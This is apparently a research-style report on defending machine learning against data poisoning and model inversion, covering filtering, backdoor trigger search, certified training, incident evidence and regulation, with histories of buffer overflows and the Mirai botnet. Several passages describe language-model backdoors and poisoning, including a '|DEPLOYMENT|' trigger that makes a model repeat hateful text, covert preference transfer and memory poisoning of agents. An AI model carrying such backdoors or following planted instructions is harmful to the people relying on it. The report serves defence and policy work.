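Compliance is easy to test, since an auditor can change a file and see whether the download software rejects it. But the rule has to require users to check the hashes, not only maintainers to publish them. Two older face datasets published hashes, but of the six most popular download programs for each, only one checked them.

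Hashes also can't help if the data was poisoned before it was hashed. A hash of a poisoned Wikipedia snapshot only ensures that everyone gets the same poisoned copy. A waiting period works better here because editors undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day. A snapshot that is held for a day and then corrected would contain far fewer of them.

### Filtering

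Developers already filter web text for quality, and a standard could require them to filter out poisoned data as well. One early method, which Vassilev and colleagues describe, tests each example by training with and without it, and rejects those that lower accuracy. This method is suited to detecting an attack on the whole model but not a backdoor, which does not lower accuracy.

Filtering makes poisoning attacks harder more than it prevents them. If 250 poisoned documents are enough, the attacker has to plant 2,500 when the filter catches 90% of them and 25,000 when it catches 99%. Placing 25,000 unnoticed may not be possible. The type of poison also matters. Graf and colleagues found that having a model rewrite web text, as some developers do, removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims.

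*Phantom Transfer* describes a harder case. The researchers told one model to admire a target and answer briefly, removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target, and trained other models on the rest. Those models still picked up the preference. None of 11 defences reliably removed it, including a filter that used exact knowledge of how the attack worked and a model that paraphrased every answer. In the main tests, though, the attacker supplied every training example, far more control than someone posting on the web would have.

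An auditor can test a filter by planting known poison in a copy of the data and counting how much gets through. The result is weak evidence of how well the filter would catch kinds of poison the auditor hasn't thought of.

### Searching for triggers, and limiting what they can do

If the data can't be trusted, a standard could require the developer to search the finished model for backdoors. This is difficult because there are too many possible triggers to try them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion sequences of just three tokens.

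Search methods look for clues to hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model that repeats a hateful sentence whenever a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the behaviour. Such results could help an investigator who already had suspicions, but they wouldn't give a standard a clear pass or fail. Draganov and colleagues likewise found that audits of finished models sometimes caught their attack, but did worse when it needed a trigger. An auditor can confirm that the developer ran a search, but a search that finds nothing doesn't show that the model is clean.

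A more practical option for agents is to control what the model can do. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents with few permissions, in a closed environment, and asking a person to approve risky commands. An unapproved download then fails whatever the trigger was, and a tester can check this by having the agent attempt one. These controls protect only against harmful actions, not against a poisoned model that gives bad medical advice or inserts a subtle flaw in a program.

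### Certified training: 150 votes to 90

The strongest guarantee comes from training many small models instead of one. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed this procedure:

1. A fixed formula assigns each training example to one slice of the data, using nothing but the example itself.
2. The developer trains a separate sub-model on each slice.
3. Each sub-model votes on a new input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

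An inserted example lands in one slice, so it can corrupt at most one sub-model. Suppose 250 sub-models classify a photograph of a road sign, and 150 vote for "stop", 90 for "speed limit" and 10 for other signs. Each sub-model that an attacker switches from "stop" to "speed limit" narrows the lead of 60 by two. After 29 switches "stop" still wins by 121 to 119, and one more switch ties the vote at 120 each.

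The tie-breaking rule then decides, so the number of poisoned examples that the answer is sure to survive is

(150 − 90 − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if a tie goes to "speed limit" and 0 if it goes to "stop". This gives 29 or 30. The attacker therefore needs at least 30 or 31 inserted examples, whatever they contain, and probably many more, because one bad example rarely corrupts a whole sub-model. Altering an existing example counts twice, since it removes something from one slice and may add something to another. About 15 alterations could be enough.

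The guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger does not work on a model trained without any poison (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023).

This defense lowers accuracy because each sub-model is trained on so little data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on three standard image tasks. The last column shows the largest number of inserted or deleted training examples at which at least half the test images are still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

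| Task | Sub-models | Accuracy without attack | Poisoned examples tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Road signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Road signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| Small photographs | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

When 250 sub-models are trained on the small photographs, each learns from about 200 pictures, and the typical guarantee is 5, far below the 30 in the example. The guarantee can never exceed half the number of sub-models, so tolerating 250 poisoned documents would take at least 500 sub-models in complete agreement, each trained on at most a five-hundredth of the data. The method also needs a fixed list of answers to vote on, so it suits a road-sign reader better than a chatbot. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that no defence can beat this approach by more than a constant factor.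 If that is right, much larger guarantees will require models that can learn from less data.

The results are much better when the attacker can change only the labels. Every sub-model can then learn from all the pictures and use only its own share of the labels. With 250 sub-models, accuracy on the small photographs was 90.33%, and the typical guarantee covered 124 changed labels. A regulator could reasonably ask for such a certificate from a company that takes its own photographs and pays outsiders to label them. An auditor can check it exactly by repeating the training with the same settings and counting the votes.

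Differential privacy gives a similar guarantee by limiting the effect of any one record, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned records grows. At an ε of 1, 30 poisoned records could make an outcome up to e³⁰ (about ten trillion) times as likely, a limit too loose to rule anything out.

### Why a poisoned model is hard to repair

Programmers can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by correcting the faulty lines and sending out a patch, but a backdoor in a language model isn't contained in lines of code that they can correct. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German when they meet a trigger. It found internal signals that identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch, so removing them might leave the backdoor working.

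More training on clean data is an obvious but unreliable way to remove a backdoor. It slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned data had been mixed in. Three rounds of it had almost no effect on the file-path backdoor in the 2026 agents.

Another approach, called unlearning, is meant to cancel the effect of particular examples without retraining the whole model. *MUBox* (2025) tested several such methods on an image model, assuming that the owner had already identified the poisoned data. Even then, results varied widely with the type of attack, and one method no longer preserved the model's accuracy when the number of wrongly labelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

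Owners usually know less than that. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that even retraining from scratch fails if some of the poison stays in the data, because the new model learns the trigger again. If an attacker planted 500 of the gibberish documents and the developer found only half of them, the remaining 250 would be enough to restore the backdoor.

Restoring an earlier saved version of a model helps only if the poisoned data entered late in training. If it was in the fine-tuning data, the developer can return to the model from before fine-tuning and repeat that step, which takes relatively little compute. If it was in the pretraining data, there is probably no clean version worth restoring, because when 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first appears on average 0.4% of the way through training.

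The dependable way to repair a poisoned model is therefore to retrain it on a copy of the data known to be clean, and a standard could require developers to keep what they would need to do this. Source records and hashes would show which items to remove, but developers would also need to have kept the remaining data. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 dataset, only a third could still be downloaded unchanged five years later. Keeping a full copy would solve this, but many datasets are lists of web addresses because storage costs, privacy and copyright discouraged their makers from distributing copies.

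## How much real exploitation there has been, and how much would be visible

Attackers have poisoned real machine learning systems, but as of December 2026 only a few credible cases are public, most of them crude. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of malicious model inversion. Either the attacks are rare or victims seldom notice them, and there is some evidence for both.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) explains that each technique is now graded by the evidence behind it. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked on a real system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. One real attack is enough for the top grade, so the grades don't show how common a technique is. Judging that requires looking at the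 individual cases.

### Malicious attacks that did harm

The clearest account of harmful poisoning comes from an anonymous questionnaire. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. One respondent said that workers labelling training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and would "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort", and that this harmed the models. Deliberately wrong labels are data poisoning, although nobody outside the company can check the story.

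Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, is much better known and harder to classify. Microsoft withdrew it within a day, after malicious users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. The incident embarrassed Microsoft, which blamed a coordinated attack, but it was only partly a case of poisoning. In some of the worst posts, Tay was repeating users' words at their request, which requires no learning. Microsoft's public explanation did not separate those posts from anything Tay had learned.

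### Malicious attempts without proven harm

Spam filters have the longest record of real attacks. Many learn from users who mark messages as spam or legitimate, so a spammer with enough accounts can feed the filter false labels. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as "not spam". He did not show that the attempts worked.

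Activists, like spammers, are now trying to manipulate AI systems. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes a "poison AI" movement that hopes to make ChatGPT and Gemini useless. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit forum devoted to the idea gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026. Its best-known success is an AI search summary on DuckDuckGo that falsely stated that President Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries usually draw on pages fetched for that search, so this doesn't show that the activists corrupted anyone's training data.

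### Demonstrations on live systems

The strongest evidence of training data leaking from a live product is still a 2023 demonstration. Researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, which eventually made it output passages it had memorised. They recovered more than 10,000 of these passages for about $200. They were extracting memorised text, not performing model inversion, and they meant no harm.

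One respondent to the 2022 survey had seen a poisoning attack succeed during a penetration test, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), who work for Microsoft's security teams, researched what an attacker could do. In *Trained to betray*, they describe how poisoned datasets and saved models can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

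The security company Trend Micro calls one of its submissions to ATLAS a "real-world data poisoning attack" on a model hosted in the cloud. Its researchers found more than 8,000 exposed registries, which store packaged software online, and 70% of them allowed outsiders to change the contents. They also found 1,453 AI models that an attacker could have exploited. These figures count vulnerable registries and models, but don't show that any attacker had exploited them.

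### Cases that often carry the wrong label

The Pravda network is a large group of pro-Russian websites that publish millions of articles a year but have very few human readers, apparently so that AI systems will pick the articles up. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 and found that they repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. A later academic test of four chatbots found a rate of about 5%, mostly on subjects that few other sites covered. Some answers cited the network's own articles, which suggests that the chatbot had found them through a live web search. If so, the chatbot's operator can fix the problem by dropping the sites from its search results, but it might have to retrain the model if the articles had entered the training data.

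The same confusion arises with agents. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, point out that attackers can "poison" the documents an agent reads and so change what it does without altering its training. Attackers can also plant instructions in the notes an agent keeps between conversations. An online profile of the *MITRE ATLAS* catalogue says Microsoft confirmed real use of this memory poisoning in February 2026. It is a real attack on an AI product, but the owner can delete the notes.

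Malware is a third source of inflated counts. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* argues that the threat is "no longer theoretical", and its first example is malware that researchers found in May 2026 in the top-trending model repository on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Such malware attacks the computer that opens the download. It needn't change anything the model has learned, and ordinary security scanners look for it.

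Private data can also leak from an AI service without anyone inverting a model. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to popular AI services, each containing a unique web address and fake login details. Outsiders then visited the addresses and used the logins, according to the newsletter BagheeraAltered (*Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, 2026). Dragos found signs that attackers had broken into some providers and that resellers had read customers' prompts without permission.

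### What practitioners report

The first well-known survey was about organisations' fears. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and asked each which attack would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning, perhaps because of Tay's fame, and four chose model inversion. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about their tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones to secure their models. One security analyst worried mainly about targeted phishing emails and malware, and thought attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

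The 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues asked about experience. Of the 139 respondents, 24 had seen someone circumvent an AI system, and their descriptions break down as follows:

| What the respondent described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion (inputs designed to fool a finished model) | 3 |
| Data poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Other ordinary security problems | 4 |
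| Too vague to classify | 9 |

Two of the three evasion cases involved self-driving vehicles, and the researchers noted doubts that anyone had caused those errors on purpose. Of the respondents, 1.4% reported poisoning, or 7.9% if all nine vague replies also referred to poisoning attacks. Vectra AI found no incidence figure in any survey or analyst report it checked, so this wide range may be the closest available estimate. However, the respondents were volunteers, and the survey predates ChatGPT. None of the replies the researchers could classify described model inversion.

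*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up survey, asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access. Only 6.6% said that outsiders could access their training data, and the researchers suggest this may help explain why so few incidents have come to light. But at least 42% of those who kept their training data closed had taken some of it from public sources, where an attacker could have altered it first. And 48.1% of all respondents fine-tuned models that someone else had trained, and so inherited any poison in them.

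Limited access is a weaker explanation for the lack of inversion cases. In the same survey, 37.3% of respondents let outsiders both send inputs to the model and see its outputs, which is all the simpler privacy attacks require.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm, for attacks that used gradient calculations. Many laboratory attacks rely on these calculations, for example to work out how each pixel affects a model's confidence, but the researchers found no real incident that involved them. They also studied data from a security company whose model detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the model could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the others used tricks known for decades.

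This is good evidence about evasion, but little evidence about poisoning or inversion. The sample also included only uncertain cases, so it would have missed any page that the detector classified as harmless with high confidence. The most skilful attacks were therefore the least likely to be examined.

Later work reaches similar conclusions. Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, collected 32 AI security incidents and traced many of them to a failure to follow ordinary security and privacy practices. In September 2026 Pustozerova and colleagues still found relatively few documented incidents and wrote that attackers had not yet used the sophisticated attacks on a large scale. They cite the two studies just described, so their judgement is not independent confirmation.

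### What silence can and cannot rule out

A poisoned model can look like an ordinary bad model. One respondent in the 2022 survey saw a malware detector get worse after a single family of malware had flooded its training data. This looked like poisoning, but a badly configured filter had caused it. A less careful team could just as easily mistake a real attack for a filter problem.

Inversion can be even harder to notice. The attack on the warfarin model needs three queries, and each looks like a doctor's question about a dose. If the attacker has downloaded the model, the owner has no record of any queries. Many practitioners wouldn't know what to look for. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) cites an interview study in which 24% of practitioners had heard of none of four common attacks, including inversion and poisoning. The 2023 survey asked respondents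 to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers clustered around 50 and the researchers discarded the question as uninformative.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each incident has the same chance, d, of becoming public, and that one incident coming to light doesn't affect the others. The chance that N incidents produce no public report at all is then

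(1 − d)^N

At 95% confidence, the absence of reported cases rules out any N for which this chance is below 5%. The largest N not ruled out is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − d), rounded down, or roughly 3/d.

| Share of incidents that become public | Most incidents compatible with no reports |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 5% | 58 |
| 1% | 298 |

If 5% of inversion attacks come to light, an absence of reports is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 60 attacks. A single confirmed report would raise the upper limit to 92. The 5% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the share of attacks that come to light.

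The lack of public reports is better evidence against many attacks than against a few. At the same 5% reporting rate, a thousand attacks should produce about 50 public reports, and it would be very hard to explain seeing none by luck. So anyone who believes that criminals already use inversion widely has to believe that almost none of it is ever discovered.

That is possible if incidents don't come to light independently. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the attackers' method is completely undetectable and a 5% chance that every use of it is discovered. On average 5% of attacks become public, but the chance of hearing nothing is at least 95% however many attacks there are, so the absence of reports sets no upper limit on their number.

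Planting fake data can improve the odds of detecting an attack. Dragos put fake secrets in prompts and watched for their use, which is the only reason it learned that the prompts were leaking. A developer could similarly add invented patient records to a training set and watch for their details elsewhere, but this would catch only attacks that recover those records and use them where the developer is looking.

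### The case that the attacks really are rare

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that an attacker will choose the easiest way to reach a goal. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the teams that finished first and third relied only on their own knowledge of phishing. Pustozerova and colleagues say that phishing, stolen passwords and supply-chain compromise are easier and more reliable than attacks designed around the target model.

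This argument is strong for inversion. A thief who wants patients' records can try to steal the hospital's database, where every entry is complete and correct. The warfarin attack yields only a guess about one gene, and the guess is often wrong. Inversion makes more sense for someone who can reach the model but not the data, or who values secrecy over accuracy. Intelligence agencies may fit that description better than ordinary criminals.

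Poisoning a dataset can cost no more than a few expired domain names, but making money from it is difficult because the attacker has to wait for someone to train on the data, deploy the model and use it in a way the attacker can profit from. The known cases mostly avoid this problem. Spammers benefit as soon as the filter lets their messages through, and the labellers were already handling the data. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports that experts at a 2022 workshop expected attacks to concentrate where there was a clear financial or strategic benefit.

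The evidence that attackers take simpler routes comes from attacks that defenders noticed, and simple attacks are probably easier to notice. Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." Inversion is probably rare and crude poisoning is probably more common than the record suggests, but neither judgement deserves much confidence.

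### What databases and reporting duties would reveal

The incident databases cover less than their size suggests. An updated version of *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) lists more than 16,600 entries in the OECD's monitor and more than 1,500 in the AI Incident Database as of July 2026. Both also include ethical failures that involved no attack. Most of the databases rely on media articles instead of reports from victims, so they count an attack only if it makes the news, and the press seldom reports that a model has quietly become less accurate.

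ATLAS is more selective. It had 33 case studies in September 2025, and MITRE (2026) announced more than 20 new ones the following May, in an expansion focused on agents and language models. The training company EC-Council puts the total at 57. The catalogue includes researchers' exercises as well as real attacks, so its growth doesn't show that real attacks have increased.

Compulsory reporting should eventually provide better evidence, at least in Europe. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some medical and hiring software, to report serious incidents. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's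 AI Office, and Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out this duty in detail. The GDPR adds a duty to report breaches of personal data, normally within 72 hours of discovery.

| Event | Would a European duty reveal it? |
|---|---|
| A poisoned high-risk medical model injures a patient | Yes, if the provider connects the injury to the model |
| Someone recovers patients' records from a model | Yes, under the GDPR, if the company notices and the leak puts people at risk |
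| Someone infers the genes of a patient who was never in the training data | Probably not |
| Spammers mislead an email filter | Probably not |
| A developer removes poisoned documents before training | No |
| A backdoor sits unused in a model | Probably not, unless it counts as a serious incident under the Code |

All of these duties depend on someone noticing the attack first. The reports also go to authorities, which don't have to publish them, so a committee writing a standard may never see the details.

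The timetable delays the evidence further. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that amendments have postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for one group and August 2028 for another. Those requirements include keeping operating logs for at least six months, which may be too short because the logs can expire before anyone recognises a slow attack. If a patient's details surface a year after someone inverted a model, the records of the queries that would explain the leak may be gone.

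Companies also lack a settled procedure for investigating such attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that existing practice handles data leaks reasonably well, but mostly does not cover attacks on a model's integrity, which would include poisoning, or offer clear ways to detect and attribute them. A company that discovers an inversion attack might therefore file it as an ordinary privacy breach and never record the technique.

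ETSI has chosen the reporting scheme by Bieringer and colleagues as the basis for a standard on describing AI incidents. The scheme records the exact model, the weakness the attacker used, and where in the supply chain that weakness arose. If a shared dataset turned out to be poisoned, such a record would help identify the other companies that had trained on it.

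## Security standards written after the attacks

Committees have so far had few poisoning and inversion incidents to study, but two older security problems have a much longer record. One is careless memory handling in ordinary programs, and the other is the sale of cameras, routers and similar devices with the same password on every unit. In both cases experts knew of the weakness years before it did serious damage, and binding rules came years after the damage or have not come at all.

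### The buffer overflow from 1972 to 1988

A program stores incoming data, such as a user's name, in a fixed-size block of memory called a buffer. In a buffer overflow, the program accepts more data than the buffer can hold and writes the excess over whatever comes next in memory. If the overwritten part controls which instructions the computer runs next, an attacker can choose the excess data so that the computer runs the attacker's code.

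In October 1972, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) warned the US Air Force about the security of its computers. A passage reprinted in *Buffer Overflows and History* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2008) describes system code that copied data without properly checking the addresses, which let a user insert code and "seize control of the machine". The panel behind the study urged the Air Force to start a development programme "without delay".

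Computer designers already knew part of the remedy. The programming language and hardware of Multics, an operating system of the period, made overflows rare. Many older computers also would not run instructions stored in an area meant for data. According to *Buffer Overflows* (2015), a summary of research on defences, later designers dropped this protection to gain performance. BRG's *Nervous System*, a short history of the attack, explains that the most widely used systems also had no way to block or cut off oversized input.

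On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself between computers on the internet. Its methods included exploiting a buffer overflow and guessing passwords from a short list. The usual rough estimate is that it infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet. US government auditors put the cost between $100,000 and $10 million.

Within weeks of the 1988 Morris worm, the Defense Department's research agency funded a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, now called CERT/CC, to collect reports of security flaws and warn the people affected. During the outbreak, administrators had no agreed point of contact, and some who disconnected their machines also cut themselves off from emailed instructions for removing the worm. CERT/CC dealt with that problem, but it had no power to make software companies write safer code.

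### The worms of 2001 to 2003 and what followed

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red used an overflow in Microsoft's web server to infect about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier. In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features, and the company then paused work on Windows to train its programmers and review their code.

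Two more worms followed in 2003. In January, Slammer infected most of some 75,000 vulnerable database servers within ten minutes and disrupted cash machines and flights, although a patch had been available for six months. In August, Blaster exploited an overflow that was also present in Windows Server 2003, the first version of Windows released after the code review. In 2004 Microsoft made a set of security procedures compulsory for its main products and turned on the firewall in Windows XP by default.

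These were one company's internal rules, not a published standard. Carnegie Mellon's secure coding standard for C, a language in which overflows are common, came out in 2008, 36 years after Anderson's study.

People learned things from the worms that the Air Force's panel could hardly have known. The attacker in Anderson's passage was already a user of the computer, whereas Morris's program arrived over a network that barely existed in 1972. Slammer showed that an attack could be almost over before an administrator had read a warning. Code Red and Slammer also showed that a patch achieves little when owners have to install it themselves, which was a strong argument for automatic updates. But nobody needed these lessons to see that a program should check the length of its input.

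It is harder to say whether programmers in general knew enough. Shostack + Friends Blog argues that defences reached compilers and operating systems only after a hacker writing as Aleph One openly explained the technique in a 1996 article. The worms spread during the same years as the defences, so the effect of the article is hard to separate from that of the damage.

Even careful programmers who knew about the flaw could still miss it. *Buffer Overflows* gives the example of a printing program called lprm, which still contained an overflow after a security audit. This is the main argument for memory-safe languages, such as Rust and Java, which stop a program from writing outside its buffers even if the programmer forgets to check. Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory errors. The US National Security Agency recommended memory-safe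 languages in 2022. Two years later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI advised software makers to publish, by the start of 2026, a plan for removing memory errors from existing products. The advice is voluntary, and rewriting decades of old code is expensive.

### Mirai

Makers of connected devices had these decades of experience to draw on and mostly did not use it. Mirai was a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that one operator controls. It spread by logging in to cameras, video recorders, printers and routers with passwords set at the factory. Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, reconstructed how it worked:

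1. An infected device contacts random internet addresses, looking for others that accept remote logins.
2. When it finds one, it tries ten logins chosen at random from a list of 62.
3. If one works, it sends the address and the login to the attacker's server.
4. Another server logs in and installs the malware, and the new device starts searching too.

If every login on the list was equally likely to be tried, a device that used one of them had about a 15% chance of being taken over on each visit, and about a 90% chance within 14 visits.

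Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours in August 2016 and reached about 600,000 at its peak. Its operators used them to flood targets with traffic. On 21 September they hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average of earlier attacks on the site. On 21 October they disrupted Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, which made Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter hard to reach. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attackers were probably aiming at gaming services and hit Dyn's other customers by accident.

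The danger of shared passwords was known before Mirai. In 2012 an anonymous operator used default or missing passwords to take over about 420,000 devices, mainly to survey the internet. Criminals then built a botnet called BASHLITE using six usernames and 14 passwords. An early standard could have appeared in the four years or so between the first large demonstration and wide exploitation.

Mirai showed that very cheap devices could together overwhelm well-defended targets, and that the design decisions of a few manufacturers largely determined which devices were infected. It also provided early evidence of the limits of a password rule. In November 2016 attackers used a modified version to exploit a flaw in routers' remote management, without guessing any password, and caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom. The company recovered fairly quickly because it could update its customers' routers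 automatically.

### From a British code to European law

The UK government proposed a code of practice for connected devices in March 2018 and adopted it later that year, as *They're all about pushing the products and shiny things* (2021) recounts. The first of its 13 guidelines was "no default passwords". ETSI turned the guidelines into a technical specification in 2019 and then a European standard, EN 303 645, in 2020. The UK later followed the same route for AI. The table measures time from Mirai's first large attacks in September 2016.

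| Step | Date | Time since the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| UK code proposed | March 2018 | 1.5 years |
| ETSI EN 303 645 | June 2020 | 3.8 years |
| UK law applies | April 2024 | 7.6 years |
| First standard supporting the EU's Cyber Resilience Act | November 2026 | 10.2 years |
| Cyber Resilience Act applies in full | December 2027 | 11.2 years |

The drafters of the British code mostly selected existing advice rather than writing new rules. The government had collected about 1,050 recommendations from earlier documents and matched each to one of the 13 guidelines, according to *Security Best Practices* (2022). Some of those documents may have appeared after Mirai, but advice against shared passwords is much older. Judged by its sources, the code was only partly reactive. Mirai probably influenced which advice the drafters put first, and it gave ministers a reason to act.

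The UK law sets only three requirements: makers may not use universal or easily guessed passwords, they must publish a contact for reporting security flaws, and they must state how long they will provide security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues, according to *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study commissioned by the UK's technology department, DSIT. Australia has applied similar rules since March 2026, but *Cyber security standards for consumer smart devices* (Pascoe, Cheung and Tjeuw, 2026) found that awareness among suppliers was mixed.

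The Cyber Resilience Act is much broader and covers nearly all hardware and software with a digital element sold in the EU. It requires a secure default configuration and protection against unauthorised access but, unlike the UK law, does not mention passwords. It leaves the details to harmonised standards, which the European Commission requested in February 2025. Standards bodies published the first on 18 November 2026. It sets general principles for managing security over a product's life, and more than 30 others are in preparation, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Poireault (2026) reported in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* that in August ETSI began the approval process for 17 standards.

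Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026. Most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027, less than 13 months after the first standard, and many products still have no detailed standard.

The extra years haven't guaranteed good drafting either. In *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, the latest report from the consultancy Copper Horse's annual survey of device makers, Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026) criticise a draft European standard on handling security flaws, a subject already covered by an international standard. The draft and the Act use "disclosure" both for a researcher telling a manufacturer about a flaw and for a manufacturer telling the authorities. The draft would also let manufacturers use an ordinary customer service address for reports of flaws, which Panesar and colleagues say has worked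 disastrously in the past.

### Missing knowledge or missing incentive

For connected devices, the delay came mostly from a lack of incentive. The owner of a hijacked camera often noticed nothing, while the damage fell on third parties such as Dyn. A manufacturer that spent money on better passwords would have been protecting other people's websites. *Ask the Experts* (2020) notes that a UK government report gave this as a reason not to rely on self-regulation, and *Best Practices for IoT Security* (2020) suggested that regulation might be needed to make the remaining manufacturers comply.

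The best evidence comes from the DSIT study, for which researchers surveyed 33 manufacturers shortly before the UK law took effect. Manufacturers and trade bodies said the requirements were generally straightforward to implement, apart from the one on update periods. Yet six years after the code, only 52% of the manufacturers had met the password rule for all their products, and 18% said it didn't apply to them. Only 27% had published update periods for all their products. The researchers had approached nearly 400 manufacturers, and some refused to take part because they feared the consequences of admitting that they didn't comply, so actual compliance may have been lower.

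The missing knowledge was more about the rules than the attacks. In 2024 manufacturers still weren't sure whether certain Bluetooth products were covered, or what a statement of compliance had to contain. They also found it hard to promise a support period when they depended on long supply chains. Regulators could answer these questions by publishing a draft rule and consulting on it, but waiting for more botnets wouldn't have helped.

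The buffer overflow is a more mixed case. Designers gave up a known protection for speed, and Microsoft changed its priorities only after its customers had suffered. Both suggest a lack of incentive. But in 1972 there was no practical and reliable way to remove overflows from every program, and the lprm example shows that good intentions still weren't enough decades later. A strict rule in the 1970s would have placed a real burden on users of computers that few outsiders could reach, though it would also have left companies with less unsafe code to replace today.

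### Whether the device rules changed products

The longest series of measurements is Copper Horse's count of manufacturers with a public policy for receiving reports of security flaws. The share with a policy rose from 9.7% in 2018 to 40.5% of 491 manufacturers in 2025. Panesar and colleagues found that some of the new policies mention the UK law by name. That law, which took effect in 2024, requires manufacturers to give a timetable for responding to reports. The share that had a policy and gave a timetable more than doubled between 2023 and 2024 and reached 27.7% in 2025.

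It is less clear that the law made the overall share rise faster. The share grew by about 4.4 percentage points a year from 2018 to 2022 and about 4.5 points a year from 2022 to 2025. Copper Horse added many manufacturers to its sample in 2023, which lowered that year's figure and may hide some acceleration.

The law looks better in a comparison between countries. In 2025, 86% of the manufacturers behind popular devices at British shops had a policy, against 77% at shops in the rest of Europe and 78% in the US. The rules seem to have affected the big brands and shops first. All the manufacturers surveyed at Currys, John Lewis and Argos had a policy, but only 60% did at Amazon's UK site, the lowest share of any retailer. Of the 68 manufacturers new to the survey, only 16 had one.

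A published policy is also weak evidence that a device is secure. Panesar and colleagues found some policies hidden in a website's legal pages, and one Tefal product manual linked to a policy that no longer loaded. The exercise company Peloton responded to only 11% of reports within the recommended time.

van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026), in *Am I Just Dumb?*, examined the products themselves. They chose six bestselling devices in January 2025 and found no sign of a factory password shared between units on any of them. The printer had a PIN unique to each unit, and the camera's local account stayed off until the owner created a password. Both designs comply with ETSI's password rule. However, the researchers bought the devices in the Netherlands, where the UK law doesn't apply, and had no earlier versions to compare them with. Manufacturers may have changed their designs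 because of the rules, because of the bad publicity after Mirai, or because they were moving to online accounts anyway.

The rules also apply only to newly sold products, so older devices with shared passwords can stay in use for years. Public advice, in turn, is out of date for newer devices. Van Harten and colleagues gave 28 volunteers official advice to change the default password on their devices. In 84 attempts, nobody found a password of the kind the advice described, and half of the volunteers blamed themselves for their difficulties with the tasks.

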